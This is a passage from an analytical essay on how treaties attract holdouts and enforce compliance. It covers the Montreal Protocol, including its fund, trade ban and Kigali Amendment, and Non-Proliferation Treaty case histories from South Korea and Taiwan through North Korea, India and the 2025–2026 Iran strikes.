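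Financial aid is a poor explanation for this decision. Early estimates of the cost to South Korea of phasing out the chemicals were much higher than the aid it could expect. A 1994 reclassification made the country eligible for the treaty's fund, but it agreed to a request not to draw on the fund. The study lists other possible reasons, such as the ten-year grace period, technical help and public concern about the ozone layer. Large multinational companies had also made clear that they were giving up the chemicals, so Korean suppliers may have expected to lose those customers regardless of the treaty.

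The study quotes no Korean official on why the government joined, so the case for the ban here is an inference from what South Korea stood to lose. The threat to electronics came from a planned ban on goods made with CFCs, which members abandoned in 1993, a year after South Korea joined, because nobody could detect the solvents. If the ban did bring South Korea in, it probably did so through a threat that members later found they could not carry out. Future negotiators may not be able to repeat this, because exporters have much less to fear if they know inspectors can't identify the banned goods. Barrett's doubts about a similar ban for greenhouse gases rest on the same difficulty.

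Taiwan also had a large electronics industry, but it could not join the treaty because it is not a member of the United Nations and most governments do not recognise it as a state. It still phased out CFCs on the developed countries' timetable. It had no claim on the treaty's fund, so it plausibly acted to keep its export markets. Paragraph 8 might have allowed it an exemption, although the wording covers only a "State not party to this Protocol". Taiwan's case suggests that a trade threat can influence producers that a treaty cannot admit, but the evidence is circumstantial. Its manufacturers sold to many of the same multinationals as South Korea's and might have had to change their methods anyway.

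### China and India: holding out for money

The ban was much less of a threat to China and India, whose home markets were large enough to support their own CFC industries. Both governments made clear they would join only if they received adequate financial help. In March 1989 the Chinese delegation to a conference in London attacked the Protocol as "unfair", according to a news report that Gallagher cites. Developing countries had over 75 per cent of the world's people but used less than 16 per cent of the chemicals, and they resented giving up cheap refrigeration to solve a problem others had caused.

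Other governments had good reason to take China and India seriously. Together the two countries had nearly 40 per cent of the world's population. In one forecast cited by Gallagher, India's consumption would grow four and a half times between 1990 and 2010 if unrestrained. By another estimate, one extra aerosol can a year for each person in China would release as much CFC as the original treaty required the United States to cut.

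In June 1990 the members agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund. It pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Developed countries contribute according to the scale used for the United Nations budget. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the committee that approves projects, and a contested vote needs two thirds of each group. The members set a budget of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover the accession of India and China. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

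This is stronger evidence than South Korea's case, because the two governments named their condition beforehand and joined after others had met it. It doesn't prove that they would have stayed out without the money, since a government bargaining for aid has a reason to sound more reluctant than it is. The sum was also small, about four cents per inhabitant over three years, though both countries could expect more later. Members added $510 million to the fund for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999.

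The OECD study concludes that the money worked first and the trade ban second. The fund brought in China and India, after which the market outside the treaty was so small that almost every other country was better off joining. This fits Barrett's model, in which a trade ban gets countries to join only after membership has passed a tipping point. The sequence is plausible, but the study also says that nobody can separate the effects of the different incentives.

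For some time, membership did not reduce the two countries' use of CFCs. The next table gives the study's figures for consumption of the main CFCs and halons, in tonnes weighted by each gas's damage to ozone.

| | 1986 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 343,000 | 39,700 | −88% |
| Russia | 129,000 | 32,600 (1993) | −75% |
| South Korea | 11,500 | 13,100 | +15% |
| China | 46,600 | 90,900 | +95% |
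| India | 2,390 | 7,000 | +193% |

China's and India's combined increase of about 49,000 tonnes offset roughly a sixth of the European Union's cut. The grace period allowed both countries to increase their use until 1999. The other members had accepted a decade of growth in exchange for a promise to stop, which was tolerable because the rich countries' cuts were much larger. The same bargain would be much riskier for a harm that a single actor could cause.

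The market may have changed Chinese companies' behaviour sooner than the treaty did. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, while firms that had switched to CFC-free models exported more. This helped persuade the government to bring its phase-out date forward by five years, according to the OECD study, which takes the figures from Brack (1996), a book on the treaty's trade provisions. The treaty's ban on importing refrigerators from countries outside it can't have caused the fall, because the list of products it covered took effect only in 1992. Foreign buyers may have turned away from CFCs before their governments required it, though Chinese exports could have fallen for other reasons.

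The fund had some perverse effects. Some producers expanded their CFC capacity to claim more compensation for closing it, and each proposal to tighten the limits became a negotiation about money. But the fund was fairly cheap. By 1997 the World Bank, the UN Development Programme and the UN's industrial agency had projects worth $519 million, at roughly $5,000 to $8,000 per tonne of yearly use they expected to eliminate.

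Members could also withhold aid from countries that did not comply. Mauritania had persistently failed to report its consumption, so the Implementation Committee recommended withdrawing the developing-country status that made it eligible for aid. Victor reports that the missing data arrived within days.

### Russia: a member that admitted it would miss the deadline

Russia already belonged to the treaty, and it warned the other members that it would not meet the 1994 deadline for ending halon use. It asked for money, access to other countries' stocks or more lenient terms. In 1995 it appealed to the annual meeting of the parties on behalf of itself, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine. The members sent the case to the Implementation Committee, which has ten member states and can only discuss a problem, publicise it and recommend what the full meeting should do.

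The committee's founders made it unlike a court because they feared that an accused government would become defensive and stop cooperating. Some governments also had their own reasons to keep it weak. The United States proposed an elaborate compliance procedure in 1987, but Victor found that it lost enthusiasm after 1990 because a strict procedure might have led to a finding that it was in breach over its payments to the Multilateral Fund, which it regarded as voluntary.

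Before 1995, the committee repeatedly asked Russia for data on its past production and consumption, even rough estimates, and received nothing. Russia supplied the data only once funding depended on it. Russia did not count as a developing country and so could not use the Multilateral Fund, but the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate international fund, was willing to pay for projects there. The GEF made its grants conditional on the committee's approval of Russia's plan to return to compliance, and the committee insisted on seeing the data first.

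Belarus, Russia and Ukraine owed about half of the $119 million in unpaid contributions to the Multilateral Fund, and the other members quietly set this debt aside. But the committee would not change the treaty's limits for countries in difficulty. It had already refused Poland's request to import more CFCs than the rules allowed in 1994 and 1995.

Russia also restricted its exports from July 1996, selling the chemicals, whether new, used or recycled, only to developing-country members and to the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. According to the OECD study, this was meant to shrink the market for Russian production and reduce smuggling. Russia was still in breach in 1996, and the other members expected the same for 1997. By then the GEF had approved projects worth nearly $120 million in 11 countries, including projects to eliminate up to 45,000 tonnes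 of yearly use. Foreign donors later paid, through the World Bank, to close Russia's plants, which stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000.

The cause of this breach, a government short of money in a collapsing economy, fits Chayes and Chayes's account. But aid produced results partly because the GEF could refuse to pay, which is closer to their critics' view. Russia was also an unusually easy case because it admitted the problem, wanted the grants and had cut its consumption by three quarters before the committee took up the matter. A government that hid its production and didn't need the money would have had little reason to listen to a committee that could only make recommendations.

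### How much credit belongs to the substitutes

A rival explanation is that the treaty succeeded because giving up CFCs was easy. DuPont, the main American producer, announced in October 1986 that alternatives could be on sale in volume within five years, given the right incentives. The same chemical industry made two of the main families of substitutes, HCFCs and HFCs. A company that made both old and new refrigerants could profit from a worldwide ban on the cheaper old ones, and its government had less reason to resist. This would support Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who classed the Protocol as a shallow treaty.

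Many replacements also cost less than expected. The OECD study reports that Texas Instruments saved over $300,000 a year after redesigning its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning. Hydrocarbon propellants for spray cans saved American consumers an estimated $165 million a year. In 1989 DuPont expected substances and methods unrelated to CFCs to replace 32 per cent of CFC use by 2000, and in 1993 it raised the estimate to 49 per cent.

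But governments couldn't know in 1987 that it would go so well. At the time, American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs a year, and the country had over $128 billion worth of equipment that relied on them. Industries insisted that no affordable alternatives existed. DuPont's own forecast had depended on incentives, and the treaty helped supply them by making it clear that the market for CFCs would disappear almost everywhere. The agreement therefore led to some of the substitutes that helped it succeed.

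Brack concluded that the trade provisions contributed significantly to attracting signatories and limiting ozone depletion. Victor likewise thought that the threat of trade restrictions helped explain the large membership. These are judgements, and neither analyst can show what would have happened without a ban. The availability of substitutes explains why modest payments were enough and why members could accept the ban, since a country about to stop using CFCs lost very little by refusing to buy them from outsiders. It doesn't by itself explain why China and India waited for the fund, or why so few developing countries joined before 1990.

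### The Kigali Amendment: joining long before the ban

The Kigali Amendment applies the same approach to HFCs, but with a much longer delay. Its trade ban will begin on 1 January 2033, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2016). That is more than sixteen years after the amendment's adoption, compared with a little over two years for the original treaty's import ban.

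Most governments have ratified without waiting for the ban to take effect. The decision published by InforMEA (2025) recorded 169 ratifications in November 2025, and by allAfrica's count seven more parties joined over the following year. *Looking back on 2025*, from the intergovernmental refrigeration body IIR, lists Pakistan and Saudi Arabia among the recent parties. If fear of the ban were the main reason for joining, many governments would probably put off ratifying until the early 2030s. They may be acting early because importers and manufacturers plan years ahead, but such a distant penalty is unlikely to explain most of these decisions.

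Generous terms probably explain more of them. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) sets out three main timetables. Developed countries began cutting HFCs in 2019 and must reach an 85 per cent reduction by 2036. Most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and have until 2045 to cut it by 80 per cent. A third group, which includes India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, faces its first limit in 2028 and must cut by 85 per cent by 2047. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

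The early limits may not have required much effort. China introduced HFC quotas in 2024. Its environment ministry says production has already been a cumulative 1.185 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent below the country's treaty targets, according to Legal Daily's *纪念《〈关于消耗臭氧层物质的蒙特利尔议定书〉基加利修正案》通过十周年暨2026年国际保护臭氧层日纪念大会成功召开* (2026). A margin that large could reflect strict national policy, but it also suggests the targets were loose.

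Payments are still part of the bargain, though members have provided less than their experts recommended. The technical panel estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, allAfrica reported. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate. The panel probably estimated somewhat high because it was optimistic about ratifications, but the agreed sum is about 57 per cent of even its lowest figure. As the later, harder cuts approach, developing countries may again make their cooperation depend on payment.

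The 22 parties outside the amendment have less than 8 per cent of the world's people. Several, including Sudan, Ukraine and Yemen, have been at war and may have had more urgent concerns. Iran, Iraq and Qatar belong to the slower group and would face no limit until 2028 even if they joined. In 2033 any state that still hasn't ratified will lose its legal supply of HFCs from members, unless it can prove under paragraph 8 that it complies anyway. This is a serious threat to a country that imports its refrigerants.

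A country that made its own HFCs would have less to fear from the trade ban. By 2033 developed countries' limits will be down to 30 per cent of their starting level, so the export market it could lose there will be much smaller. The article's provisions on manufactured goods cover CFCs, halons and some other ozone-depleting gases, but not HFCs. Members could therefore keep importing air conditioners filled with HFCs from a non-party, a kind of trade that earlier members tried to stop for CFCs in 1992.

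## Case histories: nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Unlike members of the Montreal Protocol, NPT members never promised to stop trading with outsiders, and until 1992 a state outside the treaty could often buy nuclear equipment on easier terms than a member could. Governments that gave up nuclear weapons programs mostly did so because an ally pressed or reassured them, because circumstances or leaders changed at home, or because nobody would sell them what they needed. Governments that went ahead usually faced penalties for some years, and then much of the world came to tolerate their weapons.

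### The bargain and the way out

The treaty has eleven articles, which the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, prints in full in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Article I commits the five recognised nuclear powers not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states acquire them. Articles II and III commit the other members to forgo such weapons and put all their nuclear material under safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges members to share equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but sets no deadline.

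Article IV makes Article II hard to police. Many power reactors need enriched uranium, and some countries reprocess used fuel to extract plutonium. Enrichment and reprocessing are also the hardest steps towards a bomb. A member may do both as long as inspectors can watch, so it can come close to a weapon without breaking a rule.

Article III also allows members to supply nuclear material and equipment to a state without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. Exporters took this to cover only what they sold, so holdouts faced looser inspections than members did. For example, in a holdout with one imported reactor and two that it built itself, inspectors would check only the imported one, and the government could use the others for weapons. If the country joined the treaty, inspectors would check all three.

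Article X lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It has to give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons, but nobody has to approve them. A state can therefore assemble most of what it needs for a nuclear weapon while it is a member and then leave. The treaty originally had a 25-year term. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, so the states without nuclear weapons could no longer refuse to renew it if the nuclear powers neglected disarmament.

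### Pressure from an ally: South Korea and Taiwan

President Park Chung-hee of South Korea started a secret nuclear weapons programme, Project 890, in the early 1970s. Burr (2017) traces it partly to the Nixon administration's decision in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea, in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, a collection of declassified American documents. Park feared that the United States would abandon him. In 1974 American officials learned that his government was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France. When the South Korean ambassador argued that the plant was too small to produce weapons material, an American official answered that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs.

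South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, while this programme was under way. Canadian diplomats thought Park had agreed largely because of their pressure over a reactor he wanted to buy from Canada. Ratifying didn't force him to stop at once, because he could keep collecting technology as a member and would have to break the treaty openly only near the end of the programme.

Three suppliers then worked together to stop the French sale. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) recounts that the United States demanded that Seoul cancel it, and Canada warned that it could not sell its own reactors otherwise. A French official told the Americans that France would not object to the cancellation if someone reimbursed its company, since "there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales". South Korea gave up the plant in January 1976. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger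 and his Canadian counterpart agreed that they had delivered a "knockout blow", according to HNN's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

Park didn't suspend Project 890 itself until that December, and historians disagree about why. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) reports that American officials told his government the programme threatened the alliance, and that the US military delivered a threat to end support for South Korea's nuclear power industry. An earlier American memo, released by the National Security Archive, had proposed avoiding threats to the security relationship, so Washington seems to have escalated.

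But Hayes and Moon give more weight to reassurance. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border, the United States sent warships and flew practice bombing runs every day, a bigger response than Park had expected. The CIA gave another reason, that his weapons agency had made little progress and he had no immediate need for a bomb. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* describes another view, that Park was always willing to trade away the programme and held out for better terms.

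These explanations can all be partly true, but later events support the one about reassurance. In January 1977 President Carter ordered the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons and an infantry division. By September Park had restarted the missile work. An alliance guarantee has to be maintained, because the temptation to seek nuclear weapons returns when the protector seems to lose interest. Ryu (2025) notes that in January 2023 another South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, suggested that the country might consider its own nuclear weapons.

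Taiwan needed even more supervision. It had ratified the NPT in 1970, but the United States confronted it over suspicious nuclear work in 1976, 1977 and 1978 (Burr 2007, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*). Canada had supplied Taiwan's research reactor, the same model that India had used to make plutonium for its first nuclear test. In 1976 Taiwan promised to stop all activities related to reprocessing. Inspectors found more cause for concern a few months later, and in 1978 an American team saw signs of secret uranium enrichment. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

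American pressure worked on Taiwan because Taiwan depended on the United States for protection against China, so it had to let American inspectors in. The CIA also recruited agents in Taiwan's nuclear research institute. One of them, the institute's deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, disappeared from Taiwan in January 1988, and American officials soon found a new installation for handling plutonium. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. The United States made it dismantle the installation and shut down the institute's reactor. India and Pakistan did not rely on American protection as Taiwan did, and Burr observes that Washington lacked the power to change their course.

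### Changes at home: South Africa, Argentina and Brazil

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, and it is the only country that has built its own and then given them up. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in 1990 and the country joined the NPT in July 1991, but he didn't tell the public about the bombs until March 1993. By 1990 the threat used to justify the weapons was fading. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet Union was retreating from the region, and de Klerk was preparing to negotiate the end of apartheid. Some observers also suspect that white leaders did not want a government led by the African National Congress to inherit the weapons.

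International sanctions had made South Africa poorer and more isolated, but other governments imposed most of them because of apartheid, so it is hard to credit them with South Africa's decision to give up the bomb. The treaty helped after that decision. Inspectors could examine the factories and records, which allowed a government that few others trusted to show that it had disarmed.

Argentina and Brazil stayed outside the NPT for decades because they thought it discriminated against states without nuclear weapons. Each kept enrichment plants from inspectors and distrusted the other. American pressure had limited effect. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* mentions a public controversy over American attempts to stop West Germany from selling Brazil a reprocessing plant. West Germany wanted the business, unlike France in the South Korean case, and went ahead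 with the agreement in 1975, under safeguards.

The rivalry eased after military rule ended in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The new presidents visited each other's once-secret plants. In 1991, to reassure each other, the two countries set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites, and agreed to let the IAEA verify all their nuclear material. They considered the NPT unfair and joined it only years later, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Their example is encouraging for dealing with holdouts that object to a treaty's form more than its aims, although neither country had a bomb to surrender.

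### Assurances and money: Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Russia held the codes, so Ukraine could not have launched them without first taking control, which would have been slow, expensive and unpopular abroad. But the warheads gave Ukraine some bargaining power. In January 1994 it agreed to send them to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel, at least $175 million in American help with dismantling, and promises about its security. Ukraine joined the NPT that December, and the last warheads left in 1996.

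The promises came in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in which the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. None of them promised to defend it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The deal prevented a new nuclear state but failed to protect the state that disarmed. The fuel and money arrived within a few years, but the assurance had to hold indefinitely, and one of the countries that gave it was the most likely attacker. The next government asked to disarm will probably want a firmer commitment than a memorandum.

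### Patient diplomacy

Unlike the states discussed above, most treaty members never had a chance of building a bomb, but they still had to be persuaded to sign. The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) that the United States did much of the persuading. In her account, governments closely tied to the American-led order usually joined after ordinary diplomacy, while those with weaker ties held out longer and needed high-level visits, rewards or threats. She compares Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba, which took very different lengths of time to join, with Cuba joining only in 2002.

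Gibbons's account helps to explain how the treaty became nearly universal without a trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's. It also implies that membership depends on one country, the United States, continuing to ask others to join. South Korea's ratification complicates this account because it suggests that the seller of a badly wanted item sometimes has more influence than a superpower. South Korea was an American ally that hosted thousands of American troops, and the American ambassador had urged it to ratify, but Canadian diplomats said that a Canadian reactor had made the difference.

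### What suppliers could withhold

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. At the time, exporters had no agreed rules for selling the most sensitive technology. In Burr's documents on South Korea, a French diplomat admitted late in 1974 that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to both South Korea and Pakistan. Another French official said that safeguards in South Korea would cover only the plant itself.

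Seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France took part although it didn't join the NPT until 1992, which showed that a supplier agreement could include a government that objected to the treaty. If France had stayed out, it would have gained the customers the others turned away. The group's first guidelines, published in 1978, called for safeguards on exported items and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Under these guidelines, a holdout could still buy an inspected reactor while it built weapons elsewhere.

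In 1992, after the Gulf War had exposed a secret Iraqi nuclear weapons programme, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to supply reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT were exempt. Other countries that had not signed the treaty, and so were not bound by it, could no longer buy on easier terms than those that had.

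The rule exempted existing contracts, so Russia could build reactors in India under a 1988 agreement. When China joined the group in 2004, it claimed a similar exemption for its work in Pakistan, and later used it for reactors that other members thought were new business. The group decides by consensus and has no way to punish a supplier that interprets its guidelines loosely.

Supplier controls are also better at delaying a nuclear weapons program than at preventing one. The United States put less effort into stopping the French sale of a plant to Pakistan than the one to South Korea, according to a memo from the National Security Archive that gives priority to the Korean case. France backed out of the Pakistani deal in 1978, but by then Pakistan was taking another route, building centrifuges to enrich uranium using parts from European firms and stolen designs. Losing the French plant delayed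 Pakistan by years, but it still got the bomb.

### India, Pakistan and Israel: the holdouts that succeeded

Israel built its weapons with French help in the 1950s and 1960s, has never admitted to having them, and faced almost no lasting penalty. Historians infer from declassified papers that in 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that Israel would not test or announce a weapon and the United States would stop pressing it to join the NPT. Israel's silence made this easier for both sides, since American law penalizes visible acts such as tests.

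India and Pakistan openly tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. American law then required President Clinton to cut off most aid, arms sales and government-backed credit, and to oppose World Bank loans other than those for basic human needs. Japan also froze new aid, but Russia and France refused to join the sanctions. Within two months Congress exempted food, because American farmers were about to lose Pakistani wheat orders, and that autumn it let the president waive many of the remaining penalties. President Bush lifted the rest on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

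Similarly, the United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment work and restored it two years later to gain a partner against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. It stopped aid again in 1990, after those forces had left. These episodes fit Barrett's argument that penalties lose credibility when they hurt the country imposing them. Washington punished Pakistan when doing so did little harm to US interests, so a government willing to wait could expect the penalties to end once Washington had a more urgent concern.

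India not only outlasted its punishment but also gained an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule. It began negotiating a special arrangement with the United States in 2005, and the group granted the exemption in September 2008. This let India import fuel and reactors while keeping its weapons. In return, India repeated its promise not to test and agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards, leaving eight outside inspection. Six of the 14 were already due for safeguards.

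Supporters of the waiver said that India would never disarm in order to join the treaty, that it had not spread nuclear technology to others, and that some inspections were better than none. Critics pointed out that imported fuel could free India's own uranium for bombs. If a hypothetical country mines 400 tonnes a year, uses all of it in power stations, and then imports 300 tonnes for them, 300 tonnes of its own become available for weapons. Before the waiver, a uranium shortage had forced Indian power reactors to run at around half their capacity, so suppliers removed the restriction when it was affecting India most.

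The waiver rewarded a holdout by giving India much of what Article IV offers to members without requiring it to accept Article II. It is less clear that the waiver encouraged others, since no member has left the treaty in the hope of similar terms, and few countries have a market as large as India's to offer in exchange. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and didn't get it. Since 2009 it has blocked talks on a treaty to ban the production of bomb material, arguing in part that the deal with India worsened the imbalance between the two countries.

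### North Korea: joining, cheating and leaving

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992, years after the treaty's deadline. Inspectors soon suspected that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. When they asked to see two more sites, North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended.

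The United States negotiated a deal with North Korea in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for a promise of fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The known reactor produced no plutonium for weapons during the eight years of the freeze, which critics who call the deal a swindle tend to forget. The freeze collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

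On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced again that it was leaving the treaty. Article X gives other governments three months' notice of a withdrawal so that they can respond, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that notice in 1993 and need not start again. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (2011)* records that the IAEA's board declared it in further breach that February and reported it to the Security Council. The council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test and more than three years after the announcement.

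Later, much heavier sanctions also failed. Lind and Press (2025) conclude that two decades of efforts to disarm North Korea have failed, and that it is building an arsenal beyond what minimal deterrence would require. North Korea had little foreign trade to lose, and China, which supplied most of that trade, feared the regime's collapse more than its weapons. Attacking North Korea was never attractive, since its artillery could hit Seoul long before it had a bomb.

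### Iran and the use of force

Israel and the United States attacked Iran, which belongs to the treaty, in June 2025. A 2015 deal had limited Iran's uranium enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief, but the United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then expanded its enrichment far beyond the limits. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran told the agency that day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States later joined the attack.

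The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). It also ended most of the inspections. Before the strikes, the IAEA counted 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent that bomb makers prefer. That quantity contains about 265 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235. The agency considers 25 kilograms of the isotope roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock could supply ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for seventeen months.

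A second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. The first targets were mainly military, but the war has also hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November, the IAEA told its members that it did not know the exact location of the new plant at Isfahan or whether the plant held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

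According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran says that monitoring cannot resume while the American president keeps threatening to bomb the sites. Iran also objects to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and wants assurance that what inspectors learn will stay confidential. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle prevents access and accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's fear is reasonable, since a list of what survived would help anyone planning another attack, but a government that had moved its uranium to a secret workshop would give the same explanation.

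Since the strikes of June 2025, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, most recently in September 2026. The station runs on Russian fuel, which gives Iran a reason to keep allowing inspections there. That would fit the record of supplier controls, but Iran may also allow them because Bushehr is undamaged, and inspectors learn nothing there about the missing uranium.

Some Iranian politicians want to leave the treaty. Members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill to its presiding board in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), and on 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the national security committee, said that deputies were ready to pass such a law urgently. The government has not adopted their position, and Iran remains a party. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in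 nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) judged that the American midterm elections had reduced the prospect of another full-scale attack for the time being. Iran's ambiguous position has some advantages, since leaving might invite more bombing, while staying lets it refuse inspections and still claim a member's rights.

Whether force worked depends partly on what would have happened without it. The strikes removed most of Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium, which inspections cannot do. They also left nobody outside Iran able to locate a large stock of uranium that had been under regular inspection. The strikes may have been worthwhile from the attackers' point of view if Iran can no longer enrich on any scale, but they may have made a secret bomb more likely if the Isfahan plant works. The evidence available in late November 2026 is not enough to judge whether force worked.

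Other governments will also compare Iran with North Korea. Iran stayed in the treaty without a bomb and was attacked twice, whereas North Korea left, built one and has not been attacked. A nervous government may conclude that a bomb offers more safety than the treaty, even though North Korea's artillery and its alliance with China protected it long before its first nuclear test.

### The conference that could not mention Iran

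The treaty's members review it roughly every five years. From late April to 22 May 2026, diplomats from 130 states met in New York and failed to agree on a final document. According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major reason was a sentence stating that Iran must never try to get a nuclear weapon. Anonymous diplomats told the association's magazine that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and complained that the final draft, unlike an earlier one, did not condemn the attacks on its facilities.

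The sentence roughly restated what Article II already requires of Iran. Members disagreed about whether to single out Iran by name and whether the document should also criticise the states that had bombed it. Because the conference works by consensus, both a member accused of breaking the rules and its accuser can block any conclusion about the accused member.

The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed text. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to wording about a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops occupied. The president of the 2026 conference, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, draws the narrower lesson that these meetings should not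 focus on regional disputes. The direct damage is small, because the treaty stays in force even when its members cannot agree on a text. But the failures suggest that members can no longer use the conference to put joint pressure on anyone.

### Why so few states have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. Some people credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the institutions around it for the difference. Sceptics reply that Kennedy was counting countries able to build a bomb, most of which never much wanted one. Bombs are expensive, alarm neighbouring countries and are of little use in ordinary disputes, and many of the richest candidates already had American protection.

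The order of events in six countries gives the sceptics some support.

| Country | Joined the NPT | Turned away from the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1970 | 1988, when it shut its research reactor |
| South Korea | 1975 | 1976, when Park suspended Project 890 |
| South Africa | 1991 | 1990, when de Klerk ordered disarmament |
| Ukraine | 1994 | 1994, eleven months before joining |
| Argentina | 1995 | 1991, when it accepted full inspections |
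| Brazil | 1998 | 1991, when it accepted full inspections |

Taiwan and South Korea kept pursuing nuclear weapons after joining the treaty. The other four states decided against nuclear weapons before they joined. Signing the treaty does not appear to have caused any of the six to give up nuclear weapons.

But these countries are a poor basis for measuring the treaty's whole effect, because all of them had come unusually close to a bomb. Its largest effect may have been on countries that never started a weapons programme because they expected their neighbours not to start one either, and such cases leave few documents. The treaty also helped the United States apply pressure. It put IAEA inspectors in Taiwan, where they noticed suspicious work in 1976 and 1977. Burr argues that in South Korea, Park could not have taken the last steps to a weapon without renouncing the treaty and setting off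 a regional crisis. Without these rules, the United States would have had to rely on its own spies and make its demands in its own name.

The regime in this wider sense, which includes the treaty, inspections, export controls and American alliances, probably kept several countries from building bombs, and probably more than the treaty text alone did. It also includes the superpower collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe, which has weakened since the Cold War.

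### Harmless, or only tolerated

All four states outside the treaty, or disputedly outside it, still cause problems. India and Pakistan each have roughly 170 or more warheads, by most independent estimates, and they fought in 1999 and May 2025, when both had nuclear weapons. Pakistan's enrichment technology reached Iran, Libya and North Korea through the network of its leading centrifuge engineer, A. Q. Khan, so one holdout contributed to proliferation elsewhere. Disputes over Israel's undeclared arsenal have repeatedly held up the treaty's business, including at the 2015 conference.

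Supplier controls slowed these programmes and made them more expensive, and penalties may have discouraged governments that were watching. Delay is valuable when the world can use the time, as it was while North Korea's reactor was frozen. But once a holdout had tested a nuclear device, other governments no longer tried very hard to reverse its programme. They looked for ways to live with it, and they even resumed reactor sales to India. So far, the four have refrained from using nuclear weapons mostly out of caution and fear of retaliation, neither of which comes from the NPT.

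## Case histories: chemical weapons

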